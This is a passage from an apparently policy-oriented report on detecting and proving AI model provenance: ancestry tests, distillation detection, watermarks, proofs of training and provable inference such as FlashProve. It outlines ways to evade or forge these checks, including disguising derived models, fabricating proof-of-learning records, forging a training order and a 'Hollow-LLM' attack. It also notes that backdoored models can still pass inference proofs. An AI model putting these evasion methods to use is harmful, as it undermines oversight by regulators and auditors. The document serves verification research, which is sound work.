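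## Can a model's ancestry be detected without its maker's help?

A developer can easily leave a base model off a disclosure form, so a rule about ancestry needs some way to catch omissions. Cursor's use of Kimi came out because an engineer had put "kimi" in a model's name. Without such a clue, an outsider has to look for evidence in the model's answers or its weights. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, called provenance tests. They work very well on fine-tuned models when the tester has the weights of both models, and fairly well when the tester sees only answers. Detecting distillation is a newer and harder problem.

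A provenance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the suspect model was trained independently of its supposed parent. The tester measures how similar the two models are and computes a p-value, the probability of finding at least that much similarity if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.05 or 0.001, the tester rejects independence.

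The tester can wrongly conclude that one model was derived from another, or miss a real derivation. A false accusation could start a lawsuit, lose a company its federal contracts, or make it retrain a model it had every right to use. A missed derivation could leave an unlicensed copy on the market, or leave a hospital running a descendant of a model with a known fault. A stricter threshold reduces false accusations but leads to more missed derivations, so the right setting depends on what follows from a positive result. An agency choosing which companies to question can tolerate more false alarms than a court can.

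### Comparing answers

The simplest evidence is that a fine-tuned model still answers much as its parent does. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turn this into a test that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The tester writes a large number of short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation ("To be or not to"), and records the first token that each model produces. The similarity between a candidate parent $f$ and a suspect $g$ on $T$ prompts is the share on which they agree:

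$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right].$$

Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. The tester also measures the suspect's agreement with several control models, which do similar work but are known not to be its ancestors. The tester reports a derivation only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the candidate than with every control.

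Suppose that a suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on 400. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the average rate of agreement is 0.46 and

$$z = \frac{0.52 - 0.40}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.46 \times 0.54 / 1000}} \approx 5.4.$$

If the suspect were no closer to the candidate than to the control, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 million, so the tester would reject that hypothesis.

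The samples aren't really independent, because both comparisons use the same prompts. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the candidate alone, and $c$ the number on which it agrees with the control alone. A test that allows for the shared prompts uses

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

The difference $b - c$ is always 120, but $b + c$ depends on how much the two sets of agreements overlap. $z$ would be about 11 if the suspect agreed with the candidate on all 400 prompts where it agreed with the control, and about 4 if the agreements never overlapped. Real models tend to agree on the same easy prompts, so the simple calculation probably understates the evidence.

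Shared training data is a more serious problem. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this method on two Pythia research models trained separately, one on a large text corpus and the other on the same corpus with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 80 percent of prompts, while the first model agreed with one of its own fine-tunes on only 77 percent. The closest control reached 65 percent. The test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 and would have led to a false accusation. The prompts came from the training corpus, unlike the random ones Nikolić and colleagues use, so the result shows that the error can happen but not how often it does.

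The calculation correctly showed that the two models were unusually similar. The mistake was to treat that similarity as proof of descent. A control model trained on the same data would have prevented this mistake, but a tester can only choose such a control if developers disclose their training data. Better data records would therefore make ancestry tests more reliable.

Testing more candidate parents raises the risk of a false accusation. A tester who checks 50 unrelated candidates separately, with a 5 percent chance of error each time, has up to a 92 percent chance of accusing at least one falsely. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The example above would still pass easily, since its p-value multiplied by 50 is about 2 in a million. But this corrects only for chance matches, and a larger pool is also more likely to include a model that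 resembles the suspect for another reason, such as shared data.

Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations they reported were real (precision), and they found 80 to 90 percent of all real derivations (recall). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up faint similarities unrelated to descent. Precision also fell when they used only four randomly chosen controls, to 55 percent on a set of general-purpose models and to below 10 percent on a set that included many specialised ones.

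Precision also depends on how common copying is. A test might catch 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flag 5 percent of independent ones. If 500 of 1,000 models are derived, it flags 425 correctly and 25 wrongly. If only 20 are derived, it flags 17 correctly and 49 wrongly. In the larger of the two benchmarks that Nikolić and colleagues used, 383 of 531 models were derived, so an agency screening products where hidden derivation is rare should expect lower precision. Their method's precision rose to nearly 100 percent when the tester already suspected a particular parent.

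### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the order in which a model was trained on its data, which is specific to a single training run. Language models retain faint traces of all their training data, and slightly stronger traces of what they were trained on last. Developers normally shuffle the data, so two companies that train on the same corpus will almost certainly use it in different orders. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later passages of another model's training run than to the earlier ones, a coincidence of subject matter can't explain the difference.

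The tester takes a sample of passages $x_i$ and notes the position $t_i$ at which the original model saw each one. The statistic is

$$\phi = \rho\left(\log \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. The reference is an unrelated model, and dividing by its probabilities allows for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of passages. A correlation of 0.01 is invisible in 1,000 passages, but over a million it lies about 10 standard deviations from zero.

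Kuditipudi and colleagues applied this test to 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose makers published their training data in order. The p-value was below 0.0001 for 38 of them. The other three had lost much of their base model's ability to predict ordinary text. The p-value was above 0.1 for each of six models unconnected to the Pythia training orders. If the original developer shuffled the training data, the tester can set the exact rate of false accusations, whatever data the suspect model was trained on.

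The test also showed that a widely used model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, had almost certainly been mislabelled, probably by accident. Its label and documentation indicate that it was trained on the corpus without duplicates, but its likelihoods showed no relation to the order of that corpus ($p = 0.91$) and matched the order of the full corpus ($p \approx 10^{-60}$). Researchers had been using the model to study how training works.

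The tester needs the suspect model's probabilities for given passages, which many commercial services don't provide. The tester can instead estimate them from the model's text output by querying it repeatedly. Even one query per passage, over 3 million passages, gave a p-value of 0.00016 for one OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $180 for a cheap commercial model at May 2025 prices. They also tried to identify a model from text it had already produced, without querying it. This required either hundreds of thousands of tokens or retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data.

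The main obstacle is that the test is possible only if the original developer kept the order of its training data. The "order of steps" in an ordinary provenance record isn't enough, because it covers the stages of training but not the individual passages. Storing the order need not take much space, since a program can reconstruct it from the data, the code and the random seed that controlled the shuffling. This gives developers a practical reason to keep the seed, as Audit AI proposed.

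The developer should also commit to a record of its training order before any dispute begins. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could measure the suspect model's probabilities, sort the passages to match, and present the result as its original training order. The p-value would then be extremely small even if the models were unrelated. Publishing a hash of the order on the day of release would prevent this without revealing the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to keep most of its data private could let an independent party run the test on a portion of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

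The test is therefore more useful to some accusers than others. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model already has the training order. An American agency that suspects that a product is built on a Chinese base model would need to get the order from the Chinese developer, which may not want to help. But if the base model is open-weight, the agency can download it and compare its answers or weights with the product's instead.

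### Models with several ancestors

A test that names only the closest parent would miss an ancestor of a model like the invented French company's, which descends from an American base model and a university's fine-tune. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that produces a set of likely ancestors. The tester compares the suspect's answers with those of every candidate and checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, the tester adds that candidate to the set and repeats the check on the rest until no remaining candidate passes.

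Let $\mathcal{M}^*$ be the true ancestors among the candidates and $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ the set that the tester ends up with. Given enough prompts, the method guarantees that

$$P(\mathcal{M}^* \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{M}}) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of missing an ancestor that the tester will accept, such as 5 percent. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both in 96 percent of cases and contained 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included many innocent ones. These cases were chains, in which one model descends from a second and the second from a third. A merged model might be harder.

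This guarantee applies to missed ancestors but not to unrelated models wrongly included in the set. Qiu and colleagues also show that, with enough prompts, the set will contain exactly the true ancestors, assuming that every true ancestor is clearly closer to the suspect than every unrelated model. Two models trained independently on nearly the same data, like the Pythia pair, could easily end up in each other's sets. In the experiments, a larger pool of candidates made wrongful inclusions more likely for models with one ancestor or none. The method is therefore better for drawing up a list of models to investigate than for proving a case in court.

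Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value of the first check as a "non-infringement score", which a company could cite in its defence. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for those with one. A high p-value only means that the tester found no evidence of descent from the models on the list, so a company whose real base model was missing from the list could still get a high score.

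### Comparing weights

The most reliable tests compare the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. If two models started separately, there is no particular reason for unit 17 of one to resemble unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally leaves them in the same order. The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units have the same numbers, as they normally would if the models were related.

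Zhu and colleagues applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share a 7-billion-parameter design. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values so small that the computer rounded them to zero. One related model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as its ancestor, Llama 2. For models of the same size, that exceeds the one-third compute threshold in the European guidelines, but the test still clearly detected the ancestry.

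They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, much like the Pythia pair, and their exact tests did not wrongly flag them as related. In a real case, they confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2. A second version of the test can compare models with different designs and identify which parts they share. It showed which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were used in a smaller one. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs behaved much like exact p-values.

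Some of these tests compare weight matrices, and others run text through both models and compare their activations. Both kinds inspect the models' internals to establish provenance, but they aren't interpretability, because the tester learns that two models share an origin without learning what either one computes.

| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the possible ancestor | Models tested | Results |
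|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers against controls (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers | Answers, plus those of control models | Over 600, up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Probabilities, or many answers | Training data in order | 41 fine-tunes, up to 12 billion | $p$ below 0.0001 for 38 |
| Provenance set (Qiu and colleagues) | Answers | Answers from every candidate | 455, up to 3 billion | Both ancestors found among 50 candidates in 96% of cases |
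| Weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights | 21 with 7 billion, 4 with 70 billion | All 69 related pairs found among the 21 |

Outsiders can't compare weights when the suspect is a closed model like Composer 2. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for when the tester has the possible ancestor's probabilities for each next token but only text from the suspect. A regulator with the power to demand access could have the weights compared directly. It could download an open-weight base model and supervise the company as it runs the comparison on its own machines, without taking a copy of the company's weights. That makes the base model one of the easiest fields in a provenance record to check.

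### Detecting distillation

Comparing weights does not reveal distillation, so evidence of a teacher has to come from what the student learned. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights, even if the student learned everything from the teacher's outputs. A weight comparison of the French company's model could find the American base and the university's fine-tune, but not the Chinese model that wrote the programming solutions.

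Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that a student examined alone reveals little. A student might give high probability to a teacher's text just because the text is easy to predict. They therefore compare the student $S$ with an earlier model $R$ from the same lineage, ideally one that never learned from any of the suspected teachers. For an answer $y_k$ that teacher $k$ gives to a prompt $x$, the score is

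$$s_k = \frac{1}{|y_k|}\left[\log p_S(y_k \mid x) - \log p_R(y_k \mid x)\right],$$

where $|y_k|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The likeliest teacher is the one whose answers gained the most probability between the earlier model and the later one.

Researchers trained 24 small student models on the outputs of three known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The tester had to pick each student's teacher from four candidates. Using only the student's probabilities, the tester identified one teacher about 29 percent of the time and never identified the other two. When the tester also had the earlier model for comparison, the tester picked the right teacher for all 19 students.

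These conditions were favourable because each student had one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training. The tester also needs the suspect's probabilities and a suitable earlier model. For a model built on an open-weight base, the base can serve as the earlier model, so identifying it first makes it easier to look for a teacher. This is another reason to require companies to name their base models, even if they don't have to name teachers.

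Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tried the method on real models. The best match for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was DeepSeek's R1. They present this as evidence of a possible relationship. Developers train on each other's outputs so often that the best match may be a model closely related to the actual teacher.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the comparison for models that handle images as well as text. The tester checks whether the teacher gives higher scores to the suspect's answers than to those of unrelated models. The test needs only the suspect's answers, so a company could use it on a rival's closed model. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, trains some models on the teacher's reasoning and others independently, then checks which group the suspect resembles. The two groups separated completely in the experiment,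 but a real suspect may have a more complicated training history than the models in either group.

A provider can make detection easier by watermarking its answers in advance, using a secret key to influence a model's random choices between words. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see, but student models trained on the text can pick up traces of it. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looks for these traces in a suspect's answers. The researchers generate teacher text with the real key and with many decoy keys, then measure which text pushes a small, fixed model's weights in the direction closest to the one the suspect's answers push them. If the real key ranks first among 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

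At a false accusation rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of distilled students when the watermark used a window of one token, and 45 percent when it used a window of three. The best earlier method detected 29 and 1.3 percent, respectively. The test therefore rarely accuses innocent developers, but it misses between a fifth and just over half of distilled students, even though the students in this experiment learned from watermarked text in a known subject. Later training can weaken the signal in a student's answers, but the signal remains in the weights, so inspecting them could help to establish distillation as well as descent.

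Watermarks can't settle the accusations that American companies made early in 2026 unless the answers in question were already watermarked. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August. Even a clear positive result would show only that the student model was trained on the teacher's text, not how the developer obtained that text.

### Developers with something to hide

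Deliberate disguise weakens all these tests to some degree. Nikolić and colleagues mainly consider developers who aren't trying to avoid detection, and *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. Zhu and colleagues' second version, designed to withstand disguise, held up in their experiments, but they acknowledge that they can't try every possible transformation.

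The published error rates are also biased. To measure how often a test is right, researchers need models whose ancestry they already know, and they mostly get these from developers who declared it. The recall figures therefore measure how well the tests find derivations that nobody was hiding. A ban on Chinese models would give some companies a strong reason to hide derivations, and nobody knows how much lower recall would be for those companies' models.

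A positive result from a well-designed test can still be strong evidence, because disguising a model reduces its resemblance to its ancestor but doesn't make it resemble an unrelated model. A negative result is much weaker evidence, so a company that had to prove its model had no Chinese ancestor couldn't do so by passing one of these tests. It would need to offer evidence about the training itself.

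## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer can hand over files, repeat parts of the work or let checkers inspect its machines, so that they don't have to take its word for everything in its provenance record. Showing that the recorded data and training steps produced the weights doesn't show that nothing else went into them, and neither shows that the model now answering users is the recorded one. Researchers have partial methods for checking the training steps, but no general method for showing that the developer used nothing else. They can already prove which model gave an answer, although this takes a lot of computation.

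### Re-running parts of the training

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021, largely to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have the history that led to them. The developer therefore saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training, along with the settings, the order in which the model saw the data, and hashes of that data. A verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, $\theta_i$, and repeats the recorded steps on the recorded data. This gives weights $\theta'_{i+1}$, and the verifier accepts the segment if

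$$d(\theta'_{i+1}, \theta_{i+1}) \leq \delta,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance.

Checking a sample costs far less than repeating the whole run. If a fraction $q$ of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 20 at random, using about 2 percent of the original compute. The verifier would catch a developer who falsified 100 segments about 88 percent of the time, but would catch one who falsified a single segment only 2 percent of the time. Falsifying one segment is enough to do harm, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little training. A sensible verifier would always re-run the end of training, where a change is least likely to be undone by later training, and choose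 the other segments at random.

Within a year of the original proposal, other researchers had fabricated records that passed its checks for much less than the cost of training. They altered the data slightly so that each short segment appeared to lead to the next checkpoint. The tolerance $\delta$ made this easier, since a forged segment only had to end near the next checkpoint. The tolerance can't be set to zero, because honest developers would then fail the checks too.

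### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, the kind used in most AI training, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 100.8, and that rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on timing, the model of chip and how many examples it handles at once. Each difference is tiny, but training feeds every step's result into the next, so the differences accumulate.

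Rounding differences between hardware are especially a problem for schemes that compare hashes, because changing a single bit changes the hash. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a scheme in which an auditor who doubts a developer's account trains the model again. Both sides hash their weights into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that ends in a single short code. If the final codes differ, they use binary search to find where the two runs first diverged. For a run of a million steps this takes about 20 comparisons, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million, and a referee would then need to examine only one step. Two honest runs with ordinary rounding differences would disagree almost from the start, so the scheme has to control those differences between the auditor's hardware and the developer's.

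Repeating training exactly may be practical on some systems. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that forcing a fixed order of operations slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Exact repetition is harder for the largest models because developers often split single layers across several chips, which must constantly add up one another's results. In that arrangement, the existing deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent, and the paper proposes writing new software to avoid the loss.

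Keeping a whole company's systems repeatable may be a bigger problem than the slowdown. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's network and re-running random samples of the work. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objected that exact replay requires every mathematical library, compiler and data-loading program to behave identically, and that any software update could break replay without anyone noticing. This objection is strong against a permanent duty on every training run, but weaker against a duty on a single release, because the developer could freeze the software and keep a copy.

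### Proving that nothing else was used

If a verifier could check every training step exactly, from the starting weights to the final ones, a developer couldn't hide extra data in the run, because it would change the result. A verifier that checks only a sample of segments can miss data used in the others, and one that tolerates small differences can miss small changes within the segments it checks. The starting weights matter too, because a developer could secretly train a model on stolen text, claim that its weights were the random starting values, and then accurately record a short run from there.

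Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed these problems in 2023 with proof-of-training-data, which covers any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of what data produced a model. In their version, the developer commits to a random seed before training, in a way the verifier can check. The seed determines the starting weights and the data order, so the developer can't pass off an already trained model as random or arrange the data to suit a forgery.

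They also use the fact that a model temporarily overfits to whatever it has just seen. For a passage $x$, a verifier can measure how far the loss fell between two checkpoints:

$$m_i(x) = L(x;\theta_i) - L(x;\theta_{i+1}).$$

Passages from that segment should show a larger drop, on average, than similar passages that the model had not yet reached. If a developer lists a million pages of medical textbooks but trained on something else, the textbooks won't show the expected drop. The test only requires running the model on the passages, so a verifier can apply it to many more segments than it could re-run. Choi and colleagues found that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning.

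The test works less well for data that the developer left out of the record. A verifier who suspects a particular file can check whether the model's loss on it fell suddenly, but can't test a file that nobody has thought of. A few hundred planted examples might also affect too little of the training to be detected. All of these methods require access to the checkpoints and the data, which most developers guard closely.

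Even a perfect account of the training run wouldn't show who wrote the invented French company's 38,000 programming solutions. If they came from a Chinese teacher model, the company could prove it with proofs of inference, which can show that a certain model produced a certain answer. But no comparable proof can show that a text did not come from a model, so the company couldn't prove that it had no Chinese teacher.

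Decisions made outside the training run raise the same difficulty. A developer might train ten earlier models to find the best mixture of data, or use another company's model to decide which pages to keep. A complete and exact record of the final run could still omit all of this. A limit on a company's total training compute would require evidence about machines that never appear in the record, which is why verification proposals for international agreements include independent measurements. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI development, describes how sensors could be used to infer a data centre's activity from its power consumption. The sensors would give a rough picture, but a developer couldn't avoid them just by editing its files.

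### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation produced a stated result without revealing the private data that went into it. It relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much cheaper than finding it. For example, suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The verifier can choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

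$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This avoids multiplying the matrices in full, and a wrong $C$ is very unlikely to pass if the numbers in $r$ come from a large enough range. Cryptographers use more elaborate versions of this idea to check long chains of calculations. They use commitments to fix the hidden values in advance, so the developer can't adjust them to suit the test.

A training step requires a forward pass through the model, as inference does, plus a backward pass to compute the gradients and an update to the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two systems for proving that training was done as claimed. The earlier one, zkDL, proved the training of image models with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA proves the training of an adapter for a base model. It has handled base models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes about 250 seconds to prove one training step on an A100 chip.

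That may already be practical for a small fine-tune. If the French company trained an adapter on 32 solutions at a time, one pass over its file would take about 1,200 steps. Proving them at VeriLoRA's speed would take roughly 83 hours on one chip. This assumes that proving a step of that size takes as long as proving one in the published test, which may not be true. Still, a few days of computing is reasonable for evidence in a lawsuit, and most derivative models come from fine-tuning.

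The same approach is far from practical for pretraining. A governance analysis that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimated that proving training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. The older systems also convert the model's arithmetic into whole numbers, because their proofs require exact calculations. The proof would therefore show that a slightly different calculation was correct, but not that the developer's chips had performed the one in the record.

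Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around both problems. The developer would publish a commitment before training,

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, R(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, R(\theta_0)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $R$ is the single code at the end of a Merkle tree and $\theta_0$ is the starting weights. During training it would publish further codes for selected intermediate results, while an auditor's device on the network recorded hashes of the messages between groups of chips. Afterwards the auditor would challenge the developer on random steps. The developer would re-run each one and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the real floating-point results matched both the published codes and the network recordings. The outside recording is essential because a developer that produced all the evidence itself could commit to a consistent set of results for a run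 that never happened.

They expect this to add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1's, and think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months. The estimate covers the developer's extra work during training but not the proofs that answer the challenges, and nobody has tested the full design. They list 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many leading open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K2, from the family that Cursor built on. The proposal makes a decent case that the problem is solvable, but a regulator couldn't write it into a rule today.

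### Attestation by secure hardware

Another approach uses signed evidence from the chip that runs the training. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can run programs in protected, encrypted memory. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash. A customer elsewhere checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. For training, the signed statement could also include hashes of the input data and the resulting weights, as in the *Atlas* prototype.

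Anthropic has worked on this for inference. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both the company's weights and its users' data. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the June 2025 design uses a security chip to measure each stage of the computer's startup, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match approved values. Anthropic called the document a sketch of early work.

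Attestation's great advantage is that it slows a model far less than any cryptographic proof of inference does. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests in which running a model in protected mode on an H100 reduced its throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 percent with one. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer, and the chip's design has to withstand attack. noze notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises on the H100.

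That exclusion matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing, where a customer mostly worries about other customers or a dishonest employee. In a provenance dispute, the developer itself may be the attacker, and it has the chips in its own building for as long as it likes. An inspector could seal the machines or install tamper detectors, but that costs money and requires site access. *AViD Workshop 2026* also reports that current systems are generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that building special verification chips instead would take six to ten years.

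### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a 6.5-megabyte file that does not reveal them, and then attaches a proof to a reply. A customer can then check that the commitment, prompt, reply and proof match, without a GPU or access to the weights.

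Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and the provider has to repeat this after roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes. Verification took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so it would take a customer with an ordinary computer only a few seconds longer.

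Producing the proofs takes much more computation. One H100 handled about 110 tokens per second, so a batch of 24 requests took nearly four minutes. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. It is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve's rate is more than 5,000 times that, although differences in hardware and batching could account for some of the gap.

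The proof applies to a version of Maverick that uses whole-number arithmetic and 4-bit weights, and this version doesn't always choose the same next token as the ordinary model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the two disagreed on 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another. Even at the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand tries. So it is unsurprising that none of the 192 ordinary replies described in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider that wanted exact proofs would have to serve the whole-number version, and safety evaluators would have to test that version too.

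By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for the next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't verify random sampling, which most chatbots use, and it would still accept a reply that the provider had cut short. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights.

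The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly. According to Ticong, Anthropic describes FlashProve in its repository as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in Claude's commercial services.

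Two other systems from November make different compromises. Solberg's *Sable* proves the computation of a complete reply, including the sampling, but doesn't hide the weights. An independent researcher's preprint, *FlashProve-Next*, borrows the FlashProve name and checks random parts of the ordinary floating-point calculation.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion, for its main proof of a reply |
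| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MiB |
| Proving cost | About 72 to 94 times vLLM's GPU time | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the same whole-number model | 450 seconds of GPU time, about 100 times as long as producing the reply once other work is included |
| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden | About 20,000 proofs would reveal them | Hidden by design, but the security proof for the newest version is incomplete |
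| Main gap | Short contexts, no check of sampling | Loses some accuracy compared with the original model | By default, tolerates errors in just under half of the computation |

*Sable* is particularly useful for provenance when the model is open-weight. Anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment, so a company that claimed to run an unmodified copy of Qwen could prove it to an auditor. With a closed model, the customer learns only that the same hidden weights produced each reply.

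None of these systems shows how a developer trained the weights. A provider could commit to a model it had stolen, or to one with a planted backdoor, and its FlashProve proofs would still be valid. The proofs also wouldn't show that the model had required much training. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills a nominally large model with trivial weights that take almost no work to compute.

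A proof of inference is evidence of provenance only if someone has linked the commitment to a trustworthy training record. For a model like Maverick, that link has to include the conversion to 4-bit whole numbers. If the provider didn't keep the program and settings an auditor would need to repeat the conversion, customers could have proof of exactly which file produced their answers and still not know whether that file came from the model that evaluators approved.

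### What a regulator could demand now

A regulator could require developers to publish a signed hash of their code, data, starting weights and random seed before training, then keep enough checkpoints to re-run selected segments. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would take about 810 terabytes. Resuming training exactly would require more storage, because the training program also tracks running averages for each weight. Storing all of this would still cost little compared with a $100 million training run. The re-runs would probably have to happen on the developer's own machines, under supervision, since few regulators have a comparable cluster. None of the laws and bills described earlier requires any of this.

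For smaller fine-tunes, the regulator could ask for a complete re-run or a comparison of the weights with those of the declared base model. It could also require attested hardware for inference if the model fits on available systems. According to noze, logs are the best evidence companies can currently show auditors from live services, and Amazon's Bedrock leaves request logging off by default. Requiring providers to turn it on would be an easy first step, though auditors would still have to trust the company to keep accurate logs.

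ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that regulators could use such proofs to make companies show that they serve only approved models. Proving every reply would take too much computation, but spot checks might not. If a provider had to commit to all its replies and then prove a random one in a thousand, FlashProve's overhead would add about 7 to 9 percent to the GPU time for processing the same text. The provider would have to serve the whole-number model and keep conversations under 1,024 tokens, so this could work for a pilot but not for an ordinary chatbot.

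Proving an entire frontier training run remains a research problem. Even if someone reduced the overhead to FlashProve's level, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost around $7 billion, so any practical system will probably have to check samples. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that the US government speed up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements about AI. Better proofs of computation would help with that, but an agency that wanted to know whether a developer had secretly used a Chinese teacher model would still need query logs, payment records or an employee willing to talk.

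## What can a model's history reveal that inspection may miss?

Research on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through data that shows no sign of it, suggests that people can't find everything a teacher has passed on by reading the training data and testing the finished student. This makes query logs and payment records more worth collecting. The effect is usually strongest when teacher and student share a base model, so a record of both models can give an investigator a reason to test for a fault that nothing in the data would suggest.

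### The number-sequence experiment

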